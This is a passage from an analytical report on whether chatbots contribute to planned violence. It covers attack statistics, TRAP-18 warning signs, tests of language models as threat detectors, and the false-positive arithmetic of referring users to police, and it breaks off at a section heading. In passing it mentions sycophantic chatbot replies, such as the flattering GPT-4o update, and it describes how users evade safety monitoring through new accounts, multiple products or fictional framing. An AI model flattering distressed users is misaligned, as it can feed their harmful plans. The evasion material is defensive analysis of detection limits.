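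The study gives clearer evidence on who went online and for what. Plotters who used or planned to use a homemade bomb had about 3.3 times the odds of having learned online, while those who carried out unarmed assaults were less likely to have done so. One in ten offenders had used the internet to overcome a specific obstacle in planning. The paper's results section reports that lone actors were more likely than cell members to learn online, perhaps because they had no comrades to ask, but its summary reports the opposite. If the results section is right, a chatbot would probably matter most to someone planning a complicated attack alone.

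Later work is less alarming about people who radicalise online. In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) examined professional assessments of 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales. The internet became more important over time, and those sentenced between 2019 and 2021 had mainly radicalised online. Yet the assessors judged people who had radicalised mainly online to be the least willing and able to commit extremist violence. Attackers in this group were also the most likely to have their plots foiled.

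People who radicalised online may appear less dangerous because police find them earlier, since they leave more traces and often commit nonviolent offences online. Kenyon and colleagues also could not tell what these people would have done without the internet. The result may not apply to chatbots either. People who radicalised online may have been less dangerous partly because they had no capable accomplice, and a chatbot could supply some of the help they lacked.

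### What national counts can show

Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, claims that AI is making mass shootings worse. It highlights the Florida shooting, according to NewsTalk 1230's *AI Report* (2026). One case is not enough to support a claim about mass shootings in general, so a natural next step is to check whether attacks have become more common since chatbots arrived.

Counts of mass killings and mass shootings in the United States both fell in 2025. There had been 17 mass killings by early December, the fewest since 2006, according to *Mass killings in 2025 in the U.S. hit the lowest level* (MPR News, 2025). The Gun Violence Archive counted 407 mass shootings that year, down from 690 in 2021, according to *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026). Both counts include a lot of violence by people other than lone actors, such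 as shootings between gangs.

The FBI's count of active shooter incidents is closer to the subject. All the 2025 incidents involved a man acting alone, and 68 percent were planned, according to Radio Big Boy's *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026). The count rose from 24 in 2024 to 34 in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). But it was higher in 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* lists 48 incidents for that year.

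The count also depends on which attacks the FBI includes. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, Riedman names three school attacks that he thinks met the bureau's definition but were left out of the report. Three missing cases matter when the total is 34. He suspects a political motive for the omissions but has no direct evidence of one.

With numbers this small, random variation alone can produce large changes. If attacks occurred independently at a steady rate, a gap at least as large as the one between 24 and 34 would appear between two successive years about one time in five. If the normal rate were 30 a year and chatbots raised it by a fifth, to 36, researchers would need about seven years of data before the change and seven after it to have just a 50% chance of telling the increase from random variation.

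They would also have to assume that nothing else had changed, which is plainly false. *US on track to have historically low number of homicides in 2026* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the homicide rate in 30 American cities was running 18 percent below the same period of 2025. If attacks would have fallen from 40 to 30 for other reasons and chatbots added five, the total would still fall to 35. A rise would be just as hard to interpret, because mass public shootings have become more frequent since 1966, long before chatbots, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018, updated October 2026).

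More than a billion people now use AI, so if chatbots led even one user in a hundred million to attack each year, there would be at least ten additional attacks worldwide. Spread over many countries, these attacks would be almost impossible to detect in any one country's total. Chatbots could also be preventing some attacks while accelerating others, and a total shows only the net result.

These counts also leave out most plots that police stop or people abandon. If companies refer more users to the police, attacks could fall even as more people plan them.

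### Studies that could find an effect

A useful study would compare the chat logs of attackers with those of similar people who attacked nobody. For each attacker, a company could find 50 users of the same age and country who had expressed similar violent thoughts at a similar stage. Researchers would compare how the chatbot responded to each of them after that. If it had encouraged the attackers more often and discouraged them less, that would be evidence that chatbots speed up violence.

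The study would not be conclusive, because a determined attacker might press the chatbot harder for approval. Matching the conversations up to the same point would reduce that problem but not remove it. The study would also leave out attackers who never used a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of reply but couldn't show whether using a chatbot at all is dangerous.

Researchers could also test this using changes to models, because users don't choose when they happen. They could compare what the same users wrote before, during and after the few days in April 2025 when ChatGPT ran the overly flattering GPT-4o update. A gradual release would give better evidence if the company chose at random which users got the new version first. Attacks are too rare to measure this way, so researchers would have to count statements of intent or planning questions instead. They should score only the user's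 words, since a more agreeable model's replies could make a conversation look worse even if the user hadn't changed. A deliberate trial should compare the current model with one the company expects to be safer, to avoid putting anyone at risk.

To learn what chatbots replace, researchers could borrow methods from work on social media. Tappin mentions experiments in which people stop using a service for a time, and diaries of how they spend their days. If angry people who gave up chatbots mostly rang their friends, that would be more worrying than if they went to hostile forums, because it would suggest that chatbots had been taking the place of friends. Such studies would not measure violence directly, but they would reduce the guesswork about what someone like Martin would do without a chatbot.

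Most of these studies depend on data that independent researchers seldom have. Companies hold the chat logs, and police and courts hold the records of who attacked. Moore and colleagues had to rely on 19 usable logs from people who came forward. JCOTS, whose report is mainly about emotional harms such as dependence and self-harm, found little evidence of cause and effect across whole populations. It also criticised the lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting, and recommended laws requiring companies to disclose more.

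Researchers could do much of this work without reading private conversations. They could send their analysis to a secure system inside the company and receive only totals, while an outside body matched accounts with court records. The company should not be able to choose which cases to include, since it may be defending lawsuits over some of them. Varga, who wants platforms to monitor conversations for signs of escalation, also has an interest because he developed a product that does this.

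Police could start without the companies by recording, after every planned attack, whether the attacker had used a chatbot, when that use began in relation to the plan, and what the chatbot had replied. They would need to do this even when nothing suggested that a chatbot was involved.

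## Which warning signs a model can detect

A record made after an attack comes too late to protect the victims. To help earlier, a company's software would have to identify someone like Martin, the invented technician, while he is still writing to the chatbot, with little evidence except his words.

### What reaches the chat

Some of the eight warning behaviours would show up more fully in a chat than others. The entries below are judgments based on the definitions, because nobody has published a survey that sorts real conversations by warning behaviour.

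| Warning behaviour | What a chat could contain | What stays out of sight | Harmless users who write similar things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Questions about a target's routine, a site or a method | Purchases, visits, anything he looked up elsewhere | Crime novelists, students, gamers |
| Fixation | The same person or wrong every night, in harsher terms | Lost friends, neglected work | People in a lawsuit or divorce, abuse victims |
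| Identification | Talk of being a soldier or avenger, admiration for past attackers | Clothes, weapons, personas on other sites | Role-players, novelists, history students |
| Novel aggression | A mention of a first assault | Nearly everything, unless he brings it up | Abuse victims who hit back, people ashamed of a fight |
| Energy burst | Many target-related questions or errands in a few days | The trips themselves, and he may stop chatting | Anyone preparing for a court hearing |
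| Leakage | A statement that he is going to hurt someone | What he has told family and friends | People who are joking or venting, people with intrusive thoughts |
| Last resort | A date, a farewell, a claim that nothing else is left | Possessions given away, closed bank accounts | Suicidal people, people facing eviction |
| Direct threat | A request to draft a threatening message | Whether he sent it | Screenwriters, victims who paste in threats they received |

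Some of the most alarming messages come from people who fear violence. A new father with unwanted mental images of hurting his baby may describe them in detail to find out whether he is dangerous. A woman may paste in her former husband's threats and ask what to do, and a classifier that doesn't account for who wrote them could flag her as the person making them.

People also can't always tell whether a threat is real. *An Exploration of K–12 School Shooting Threats in the United States*, by Peterson, Densley and colleagues, examined 1,000 threats made over four years. In 40 percent of cases, it was unclear whether the threat was real or a joke.

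Models are best at detecting warning signs that are stated plainly. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes pilot studies in which models recognised explicit suicidal intent but were inconsistent with vaguer remarks. When one user mentioned wondering about death lately, the model treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis help. Martin's message that it will all be over on Friday is just as vague, because it doesn't name a victim or an act.

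### ChatGPT and two trained coders

Acklin and colleagues ran the closest test of a model on these exact signs. They compared how ChatGPT-4o and two people trained on the TRAP-18 coded the same 2,850-word summary of a real case. Around the time his divorce became final, a man in his sixties with a history of psychosis had emailed threats to bomb a courthouse, several universities and other places.

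ChatGPT listed the wrong indicators when it described the TRAP-18, so the researchers first gave it a teaching guide of about 2,400 words. They also told it to mark a sign as absent if the evidence wasn't clear. The two people took 3 hours and 2.5 hours, and ChatGPT took less than two minutes.

ChatGPT and the two people agreed on all eight warning behaviours, marking fixation, leakage and direct threats as present and the other five as absent. They agreed less on the ten distal characteristics. The two people agreed with each other on eight, while ChatGPT agreed with one of them on eight and the other on six.

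One of those disagreements was plainly ChatGPT's mistake. It marked the man as having failed to join an extremist group because he had no known ties to one, but the item applies only if he had wanted to join. Rewording the item removed the error, and with the new wording ChatGPT also found a history of criminal violence that neither person had found.

The researchers also repeated the original task five times, and only two runs matched the human coders on all eight warning behaviours. Of the other three, one missed fixation, one added identification and one added last resort. They had meant to prevent such variation by setting the model's randomness to zero, but they apparently typed that request into the chat, which would not have changed the setting.

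This is a promising result from a very small test. Five of the eight signs were absent, so the study didn't test whether ChatGPT would notice planning or last resort in someone who showed them. The lead author was also one of the coders, and his ratings served as the standard for the others.

The case also shows that coding signs correctly is very different from judging danger. Under the TRAP-18, even one warning behaviour calls for active management, and this man showed three. Yet the FBI agents who interviewed him agreed that he wasn't going to hurt anyone and didn't have the means.

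Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with a 2026 model. The nearest comparison with several models is a doctoral dissertation on school threats, which its author summarises in Riedman's *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* Six leading models rated the severity of six fictitious threats that 245 police officers had rated in an earlier study. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' average and varied less. Riedman concludes that a model could be the only assessor in a rural school without trained staff. That goes well beyond the evidence, because six scenarios are very few and the officers' average may be wrong. The threats were also invented, so nobody could check the ratings against real outcomes.

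### Why a live chat is harder

Someone had prepared the summary that ChatGPT coded by going through hospital records, court history and an FBI interview, choosing what mattered and putting it in order. The summary included explicit statements that the man had no access to weapons and that nobody had accused him of approaching a target, so ChatGPT only had to find them.

If a user never mentions a weapon, the model can't tell whether they don't own one or just haven't brought it up. Investigators can reasonably mark unclear signs as absent after looking for them, but in a chat most of the signs would be unknown. A chat log is at best a partial substitute for an interview, and it can't replace what relatives and official records would add.

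A system that reads Martin's messages on Tuesday also has to decide what to do without knowing what he will write on Thursday. It has to find the few relevant lines among recipes, work emails and everything else he uses the chatbot for.

### Errors in labelling violent thoughts

Moore and colleagues had to solve that search problem when they labelled the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. They had Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well a label fitted. They counted only scores of 9 or 10 for violent thoughts, and their instructions excluded fiction, games, role play and metaphor.

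The model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 82 of them (61.7 percent). It did better on suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81 (85.2 percent). These logs came from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong. Violent thoughts are rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the labels there would probably be mistaken.

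The number of messages the model missed is harder to estimate. In a check of 560 messages covering all 28 labels, it caught 96 percent of those that human raters thought deserved the label. But half of the messages were chosen because the model had already marked them. Among the 280 chosen at random, it caught 19 of the 25 that raters thought deserved the label, or 76 percent. Only ten of those random messages tested the label for violent thoughts, far too few for something so rare, so the true number of missed messages could be small or large.

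The researchers revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role play from sincere statements, but participants sometimes moved from one to the other within a single log. One participant began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A rule that ignores fiction would have correctly excluded the early messages, but it would also have missed the later ones, when the participant was sincere.

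Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people read them. Human review can be hard to sustain, though. *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* describes a system that looks for threats in customer calls. Manual review found it about 93 percent accurate but took too much work to continue, so the developers had a second model check the first. Two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a person's check.

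Using several models can still help. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well software detects mental health crises, a majority vote among several models labelled examples significantly better than a single model did. Clinicians labelled the 600 test examples and recorded when each crisis took place. Recording the timing would also be useful for violence, since a man who says he once wanted to kill his stepfather is in a different position from one who says he wants to now.

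### Detection over time

A model that sees only four messages at a time can't detect fixation, which develops over weeks. It would also miss the shift from complaining about the director to calling oneself a soldier. Ordinary safety filters struggle to detect gradual change even within one conversation. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, tested several filters on dialogues in which a reply was harmful because of its context, not abusive language. They measured how often a filter rated a random harmful dialogue as more harmful than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter from 2024, scored 0.59.

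Their own method, which tracks how likely the chatbot is to use emotionally charged words as it writes a reply, scored 0.67, an improvement but still a weak result. The method can misclassify therapist-like sympathy as encouragement. It also rates the chatbot's replies, not the user's intent, so a user could describe an attack plan to a polite chatbot without raising the rating much.

OpenAI monitors ChatGPT with classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering and can consider a longer exchange. Hash-matching compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones, so it could recognise a copy of an earlier attacker's video but not a new threat. Staff review what these tools flag, including the user's behaviour over time. They can correct false alarms, but they can't catch a user whom the tools never flagged. OpenAI's account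 of the process gives no error rates.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced a change aimed at risks that emerge slowly. A specially trained model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. Suppose Martin writes in March that the director deserves to suffer, then opens a new chat in April and asks which evenings the director works late. The question looks ordinary by itself, but a note about the March conversation should make ChatGPT more cautious.

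OpenAI reported how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in internal tests that imitated high-risk conversations:

| Type of test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 16% improvement | 50% improvement |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% improvement | 39% improvement |

It gave no starting scores, so these gains are hard to judge. An improvement of 52 percent could mean that safe responses rose from 20 in every hundred to about 30, leaving about 70 failures, or from 60 to about 91, leaving about nine.

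Since a score can't go above 100 percent, the figure implies that the earlier score across conversations was at most 66 percent, or at most 48 percent if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, before the change ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these harm-to-others tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the tests, so ChatGPT may have performed much better in everyday use.

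The tests also measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether the company's reviewers are now alerted to more of the users they would find worrying, or whether the system wrongly treats more novelists as dangerous. OpenAI says people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but few of those chats involve a murder plot, so the result is weak evidence about how the system treats novelists.

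The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That is a good score, but a few summaries could still contain serious mistakes. If a note said that a user wanted to kill her boss and left out that she was describing a fictional character, the error could affect her later chats.

OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long. The limit protects users' privacy, and the law may also lead companies to set one. Hanson points out that conclusions about a person's mental state can count as protected health data in Washington and Connecticut. But some attackers plan for a year or more, and a note that expires after a month would do little to help detect them.

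### Bias in judgments about violence

A model may also judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. The evidence is indirect. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) gave six models ten everyday conflicts from a questionnaire used to study violent behaviour, and told them to respond as a person of a particular race, age and American county.

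When the models had to choose from a list, they all picked the most passive response, whatever the persona. Myers and Gao then measured how probable a violent response was within five models, and found much larger differences. Violence was the most likely type of response in 13 percent of cases for a small Llama model and 77 percent for a DeepSeek model. The probabilities also changed with race, age and place, often in different directions for different models. The most consistent pattern was that the models generally gave violent responses a lower probability for 15-year-olds than for adults of 25 or 35, although criminologists find the opposite.

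This shows that a few words about someone's background can change what a model associates with violence. It doesn't prove that a company's flags are biased, because playing a teenager is a different task from judging one. But if a detection system had the same age pattern, it might underrate the risk from teenagers, who carry out many school shootings. Myers and Gao advise violence prevention programmes not to use language models for detection yet. They also cite concerns that models misread slang and other language that depends on a community's culture.

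The models in Riedman's study were more consistent than the police officers, but a consistent model can still misjudge everyone in a particular group. A company could test for this fairly cheaply by running the same transcripts through its system with different names, dialects and religions, and comparing how often it flags each version.

### New accounts and other products

A user who wants to avoid detection can open another account, and the company may not find it, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. In the new account, a fixation that has been building for months looks like a first complaint, and any safety summary from the old account is useless unless the company connects the two. But a reader can still recognize an explicit plan or a statement of intent from a single message.

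Splitting the conversation between products has a similar effect. Threat assessors told Mother Jones (2026) that urgent cases had involved language models other than ChatGPT. If Martin complained about the director to one chatbot and asked another about the building, each company might see too little to worry about.

Martin could also pose as a harmless user by saying he is writing a novel. The claim proves very little either way, since real novelists say it too. A better clue is whether he needs facts about a real person, because a novelist can invent a character's schedule, while Martin needs to know which evenings the director works late.

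### Ranking the signs

The survey of people who had threatened someone gives a rough idea of how informative each sign is once somebody knows about it. The percentages come from counts that Almond and colleagues published. The order of the signs is a judgment about chats that also reflects how much of each sign a company could see.

| Rank | Sign | Share of the 133 who became violent | Share of the 124 who did not |
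|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pathway | 68% | 19% |
| 2 | Last resort | 61% | 19% |
| 3 | Leakage | 61% | 14% |
| 4 | Identification | 62% | 16% |
| 5 | Fixation | 67% | 31% |
| 6 | Energy burst | 65% | 17% |
| 7 | Novel aggression | 62% | 15% |
| 8 | Direct threat | 83% | 73% |

Six of the signs are hard to rank on these figures alone, since each was roughly three to four times as common in the violent group. They also tended to occur in the same people. Considered alone, pathway behaviour was associated with about 11 times the odds of violence, but only about four times once the researchers adjusted for energy burst and novel aggression. A system that added up the signs would therefore count some evidence twice.

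Pathway behaviour ranks first because it has distinguished attackers from others in every comparison, and because some of the planning may happen in the chat. It is most informative when the user asks about a real person or place they have already complained about, which rules out most students and novelists.

Last resort ranks second because it suggests how soon something might happen. Many of the harmless people who write this way are suicidal, and they also need a careful reply, though not necessarily a police visit. The repeated ChatGPT runs gave inconsistent results for this sign, which is a reason to have a person check it quickly.

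An explicit statement of intent, known as leakage, is the easiest sign to detect, and it can reveal the purpose of an otherwise ordinary question. It still ranks third because many people say similar things when they are joking, venting or describing thoughts that frighten them, and because studies conflict on whether leakage distinguishes attackers from other people. Identification has better support from studies of terrorists, but role play looks almost identical to it.

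Fixation does not rank higher among the warning signs because nearly a third of the people who never became violent reported it, and because a chat log may not show the decline in the rest of a person's life that separates fixation from a strong interest. Chat logs can show repetition better than almost any other source, but fixation is mainly useful as background that makes a later question about the target more worrying.

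Energy burst and novel aggression happen mostly away from the screen, and a user may even write less during an energy burst. Both signs would rank much higher for an assessor who could talk to the family. If a user does mention a first assault, a reviewer should take it seriously.

Direct threats rank last among the warning signs. They barely distinguished the two groups in the survey, partly because everyone in it had threatened someone, and people seldom direct threats at a chatbot. If a user asks for help writing a threat, the chatbot still has good reason to refuse and ask what has happened.

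## False positives and what they cost

A warning sign can be four times as common among violent people as among others and still point to the wrong person almost every time, because so few people ever carry out an attack. Martin, the invented technician, is one user among hundreds of millions. Others write threats into screenplays or rage about a former boss, and software that looks for people like Martin will flag many of them too.

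### How often a flag is right

The base rate is the share of users who will carry out an attack. Sensitivity is the share of these future attackers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless users it does not flag. These three rates determine the test's positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of flagged users who will carry out an attack.

To work it out, multiply the number of attackers by the sensitivity, which gives the true flags. Then multiply the number of harmless users by 1 minus the specificity, which gives the false ones. The positive predictive value is the true flags divided by all the flags. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, this is Bayes' theorem:

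PPV = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, and 100 of them will carry out an attack in the coming year and reveal something of it in their chats. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity would flag 90 of them. If its specificity were 99.9 percent, it would also flag one in every thousand harmless users, or about 900,000 people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be a future attacker.

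Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they recognise 80 percent of the flagged attackers and clear 99 percent of the harmless people. They refer 72 attackers and about 9,000 others to the police. Fewer than 1 percent of the people referred are attackers, and the process has missed 28 attackers.

Catching more of the attackers would hardly change this. If the classifier and the reviewers missed nobody, they would refer 100 attackers along with the same 9,000 harmless people, and about 1.1 percent of referrals would be right. For half of referrals to be right at the original detection rate, the process could wrongly refer only one harmless user in 12.5 million. To be 95 percent sure the error rate was that low, a company would have to check about 37 million harmless users without finding a single wrongful referral.

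The assumed specificity is also more demanding than it looks, because it covers a whole year of each person's chats. If the classifier instead wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations at random, a harmless person with 300 conversations a year would have about a one in four chance of being flagged at least once. Real mistakes would probably be concentrated among certain people, such as crime novelists, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

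### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one part of the example and keeps the rest.

| Version | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 72 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| Lower threshold (98% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 78 | 90,000 | 0.09% |
| Higher threshold (50% sensitivity, 99.999% specificity) | 40 | 90 | 31% |
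| Reviewers clear only 80% of the false flags | 72 | 180,000 | 0.04% |
| Wider outcome, with 90,000 dangerous users | 64,800 | 9,000 | 88% |

The threshold is the score at which the classifier flags someone. Lowering it adds six attackers and 81,000 harmless people to the referrals. If a company raised it until only explicit statements that specify a victim and a date counted, a much larger share of its referrals would be correct, but it would miss 60 of the 100 attackers.

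The original example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. They see a harmless user's chat only because something in it looked dangerous to the software, and they read the same words without any added context. If the classifier mistook a joke for a threat, a reviewer may too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who graded the chatbot's replies to people in distress agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Grading replies is a different task from judging users, but that level of agreement doesn't suggest that 99 percent accuracy would be easy to reach.

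Looking for more common kinds of violence raises the share of correct referrals the most. Stalking and domestic violence are far more frequent than mass shootings. If one user in 10,000 will commit serious violence of this kind and reveal it, which is the assumption in the last row, 88 percent of referrals are correct. But angry former partners who never hurt anyone are common too, and they may write much like the dangerous ones. If reviewers cleared only 80 percent of the false flags here as well, the share of correct referrals would fall to 26 percent.

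### Signs that ordinary people share

Adding background signs, such as a lost job or a bereavement, would probably not improve a company's system. In Clemmow and colleagues' Base Rate Study, members of the public reported such stresses more often than researchers had recorded them for lone-actor terrorists. Even if the researchers missed some of the terrorists' troubles and the true rates were equal, these signs would not help to tell the groups apart.

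The value of a warning sign depends on how much more common it is among attackers than among everyone else. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the factor by which the sign multiplies the odds that a person is an attacker. A stress that is equally common in both groups leaves the odds unchanged. Exposure to extremism and a morality that supports violence were more common among the terrorists, so they would raise the odds.

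In the example, the odds that a random user is a future attacker start at 1 to 9 million. A flag from the classifier multiplies them by 900, and a reviewer's agreement multiplies them by another 80, to 1 to 125. A sign four times as common among attackers alone would raise the starting odds only to about 1 to 2.25 million. Even if a user showed all eight warning behaviours, each independent of the others and four times as common among attackers, the odds would be about 1 to 137.

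That calculation is too pessimistic about some signs. The factor of four roughly matches the survey by Almond and colleagues, in which everyone had threatened somebody. Ordinary users almost never plan an attack, so real planning would raise the odds by much more than that among them. Losing a job would not, because it is far more common.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for two other rare kinds of conversation. It estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 630,000 and 1.35 million people a week, with some in both groups.

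OpenAI warns that these figures may change significantly, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when something is rare. For example, the illustrative classifier, with 99.9 percent specificity, would flag 0.1 percent of users for psychosis even if nobody had it, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimate. OpenAI also accepts that a system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with the illustrative classifier's sensitivity and specificity would flag about 11 healthy people for every sick one.

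No company seems to publish a similar rate for signs of violence. The overview figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for January to June 2026 include 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, but no count of users flagged for violence or referred to the police. The child-safety figure suggests that counting police referrals is feasible. Without a count for violence, outsiders can't tell whether the referrals that reach the news are typical, and a referral is much less likely to reach the news if the police find nothing.

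### What a wrong flag costs

The mildest common penalty is losing an account. A novelist banned because a reviewer mistook her murder scenes for a threat loses her saved conversations and perhaps a tool she uses for work. She can appeal, but whoever hears the appeal may make the same mistake.

A police visit is worse, even when it is brief and polite. It can frighten children, and neighbours or an employer may hear of it. If a classifier misreads one group's slang more often than another's, the first group will get more of these visits without being any more dangerous.

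False positives may also harm people who were never flagged, if fear of being reported stops them from asking for help. A new father with unwanted images of hurting his baby needs someone to tell him that such thoughts are common and that having them doesn't mean he will act on them. He may not ask if he thinks he could be reported to the police. If the same fear stopped one in a hundred of the users who write about suicidal plans from doing so, that would be 13,500 people a week. Some of them might talk to a friend instead, but others would tell no one.

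Wrong referrals would take up less police time than their number suggests. At ten hours each, 9,000 of them would occupy about 47 officers, spread over many countries, for a year. The loss of attention could matter more, because an officer who has followed up a hundred referrals and found nothing may take less care with the next one, which could be about Martin.

### A farmer in Brazil

Detention does more harm than any of these, and one disputed case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a detention was a mistake. On 19 June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had spent about two months writing to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and himself. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the ministry passed the messages to the state police.

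*Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (Diário do Nordeste, 2026) reports the arrest of a farmer accused of planning to kill his son to avoid paying child support. A police official said the arrest came one day before the planned killing. The farmer had written that he was hiring a gunman, that he already had a weapon, a rope and poison, and that he meant to attack schools and churches. Police suspected him of making threats, inciting crime and attempted homicide. He denied ever intending to kill the boy.

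BBC News Brasil returned to the case in September, and its account spread to other countries through summaries. *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!* (Uçar, 2026) reports that officers who searched the farmer's home found bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the state's cybercrime police thought the motive was anger over child support. The farmer had also written that killing four criminals at a place where drugs were sold would make him famous in his town.

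The farmer's lawyer says his client was only writing nonsense to a chatbot and took no practical steps, according to Вечерний Бишкек's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*. The defence also objects that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so nobody can check whether the chatbot provoked him. He left jail on 13 August, after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to a delay in the investigation, so the release doesn't show that he was harmless.

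In September investigators were still examining his phone and the seized items to find out whether he had begun to prepare. The bottles might be important evidence or ordinary farm supplies. The summaries of the search don't mention the weapon he had claimed to own. The rope fits a plan for suicide at least as well as a plan for murder.

He specified a victim and a date in his messages and claimed to have the means, so a reviewer would probably have referred him even under a high threshold. But he also switched between a child, schools, churches, police officers and drug dealers as targets, which might suggest that he was fantasizing, or that he was desperate and had not yet settled on a target. The referral may have saved a boy's life a day before the planned attack, but if he wasn't serious, he spent 54 days in jail over things he typed.

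Further investigation may show whether he prepared an attack, but it can't show what he would have done on 20 June. For the same reason, a company can't calculate its precision by counting how many of the people it referred went on to attack.

### The death of Alex Taylor

Вечерний Бишкек reports that the farmer had also considered attacking police officers so that they would kill him. A police visit meant to prevent the death of someone in that state can instead cause it.

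In 2025, police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, shot and killed Alex Taylor, who believed that OpenAI had murdered his ChatGPT companion. No company had referred him. His father, Kent Taylor, told the local television station WPTV that his son had been using AI to write a dystopian novel and had named the chatbot Juliet.

The father called the emergency number, and his son then picked up a knife and said he would commit "suicide by cop", according to the website Suggest. The father called again to warn the police. While waiting outside, the son told ChatGPT that he was "dying today" and wanted to talk to Juliet, and it gave him details of crisis services. Body-camera video shows him charging at the two officers as they arrived, according to WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer involved shooting*.

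Once he charged, the officers had almost no time to do anything else. His father mainly objects to what happened before that. He says the police treated a mental health crisis as a tactical situation and sent no crisis team, despite his warning.

Taylor was dangerous at that moment, so this was not a false alarm. But the visit ended in his death even though a relative who knew him and could see what he was doing had warned the police. Officers acting on a company's referral would usually know much less about the person they were visiting.

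A single death can't show how often such visits go wrong. If one wrong visit in 10,000 ended in a death, the 9,000 wrong visits in the original example would cause about one death a year. Visits to the 72 real attackers might well save more lives than that, so low precision alone doesn't rule out calling the police. But if reviewers cleared only 80 percent of the false flags, police would make 180,000 wrong visits a year, causing about 18 deaths, to reach the same 72 attackers.

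### Matching the response to the precision

Not all of these 9,000 people should arguably count as errors, because the error rate depends on what the flag triggers. A man who writes about killing his former wife but would never do it may still be suicidal, psychotic or sleeping three hours a night. If a third of the 9,000 were in some sort of crisis, an offer of counselling would suit about 34 percent of the people referred, including the attackers, while a police visit to stop an attack would suit 0.8 percent.

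This is a good argument for offering help widely, but it doesn't justify sending armed officers to everyone who might need help. Offering help also works only if people can accept it without fear. If a counsellor passed every alarming remark to the police, users would soon avoid them.

If people would accept 19 unnecessary police visits to reach one real attacker, a company or the police should act on flags only when at least one in 20 is right, which is a precision of 5 percent. More generally, the precision must be above C ÷ (B + C), where C is the harm of acting against a harmless person and B is the benefit of acting against a dangerous one.

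The limits in this table are judgments about how many harmless people each response could reasonably affect, and other people would choose different ones.

| Response | Harmless people affected per attacker, at most | Precision required |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers more carefully and asks what the user means | 100,000 | About 0.001% |
| A reviewer reads the conversation | 10,000 | About 0.01% |
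| The service offers a conversation with a trained counsellor | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| The company closes the account | 100 | About 1% |
| A crisis worker visits without police | 50 | About 2% |
| Police visit | 19 | 5% |
| Police detain the person | 1 | At least 50%, with evidence from outside the chat |

Closing an account does less harm than a visit, but it still needs fairly high precision because it also does less good. A dangerous user can open another account the same day. The limits for the counsellor and the crisis worker are probably too strict, because only attackers are counted as correct flags, even though other people would also be glad of the help.

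In the original example, the classifier's flags are barely good enough to justify human review. The reviewers' referrals are good enough to justify offering a counsellor, but they fall well short of the table's threshold for a police visit. Someone concerned mainly with attacks that have many victims could reasonably lower that threshold from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the referrals would still fall slightly short.

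Police can check their records and telephone a relative before visiting anyone. If those checks ruled out 90 percent of the harmless people but only 5 percent of the attackers, about 900 harmless people and 68 attackers would remain, so about 7 percent of the visits would be to an attacker. The officers would also know something about each person before arriving.

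## When a company should tell the police

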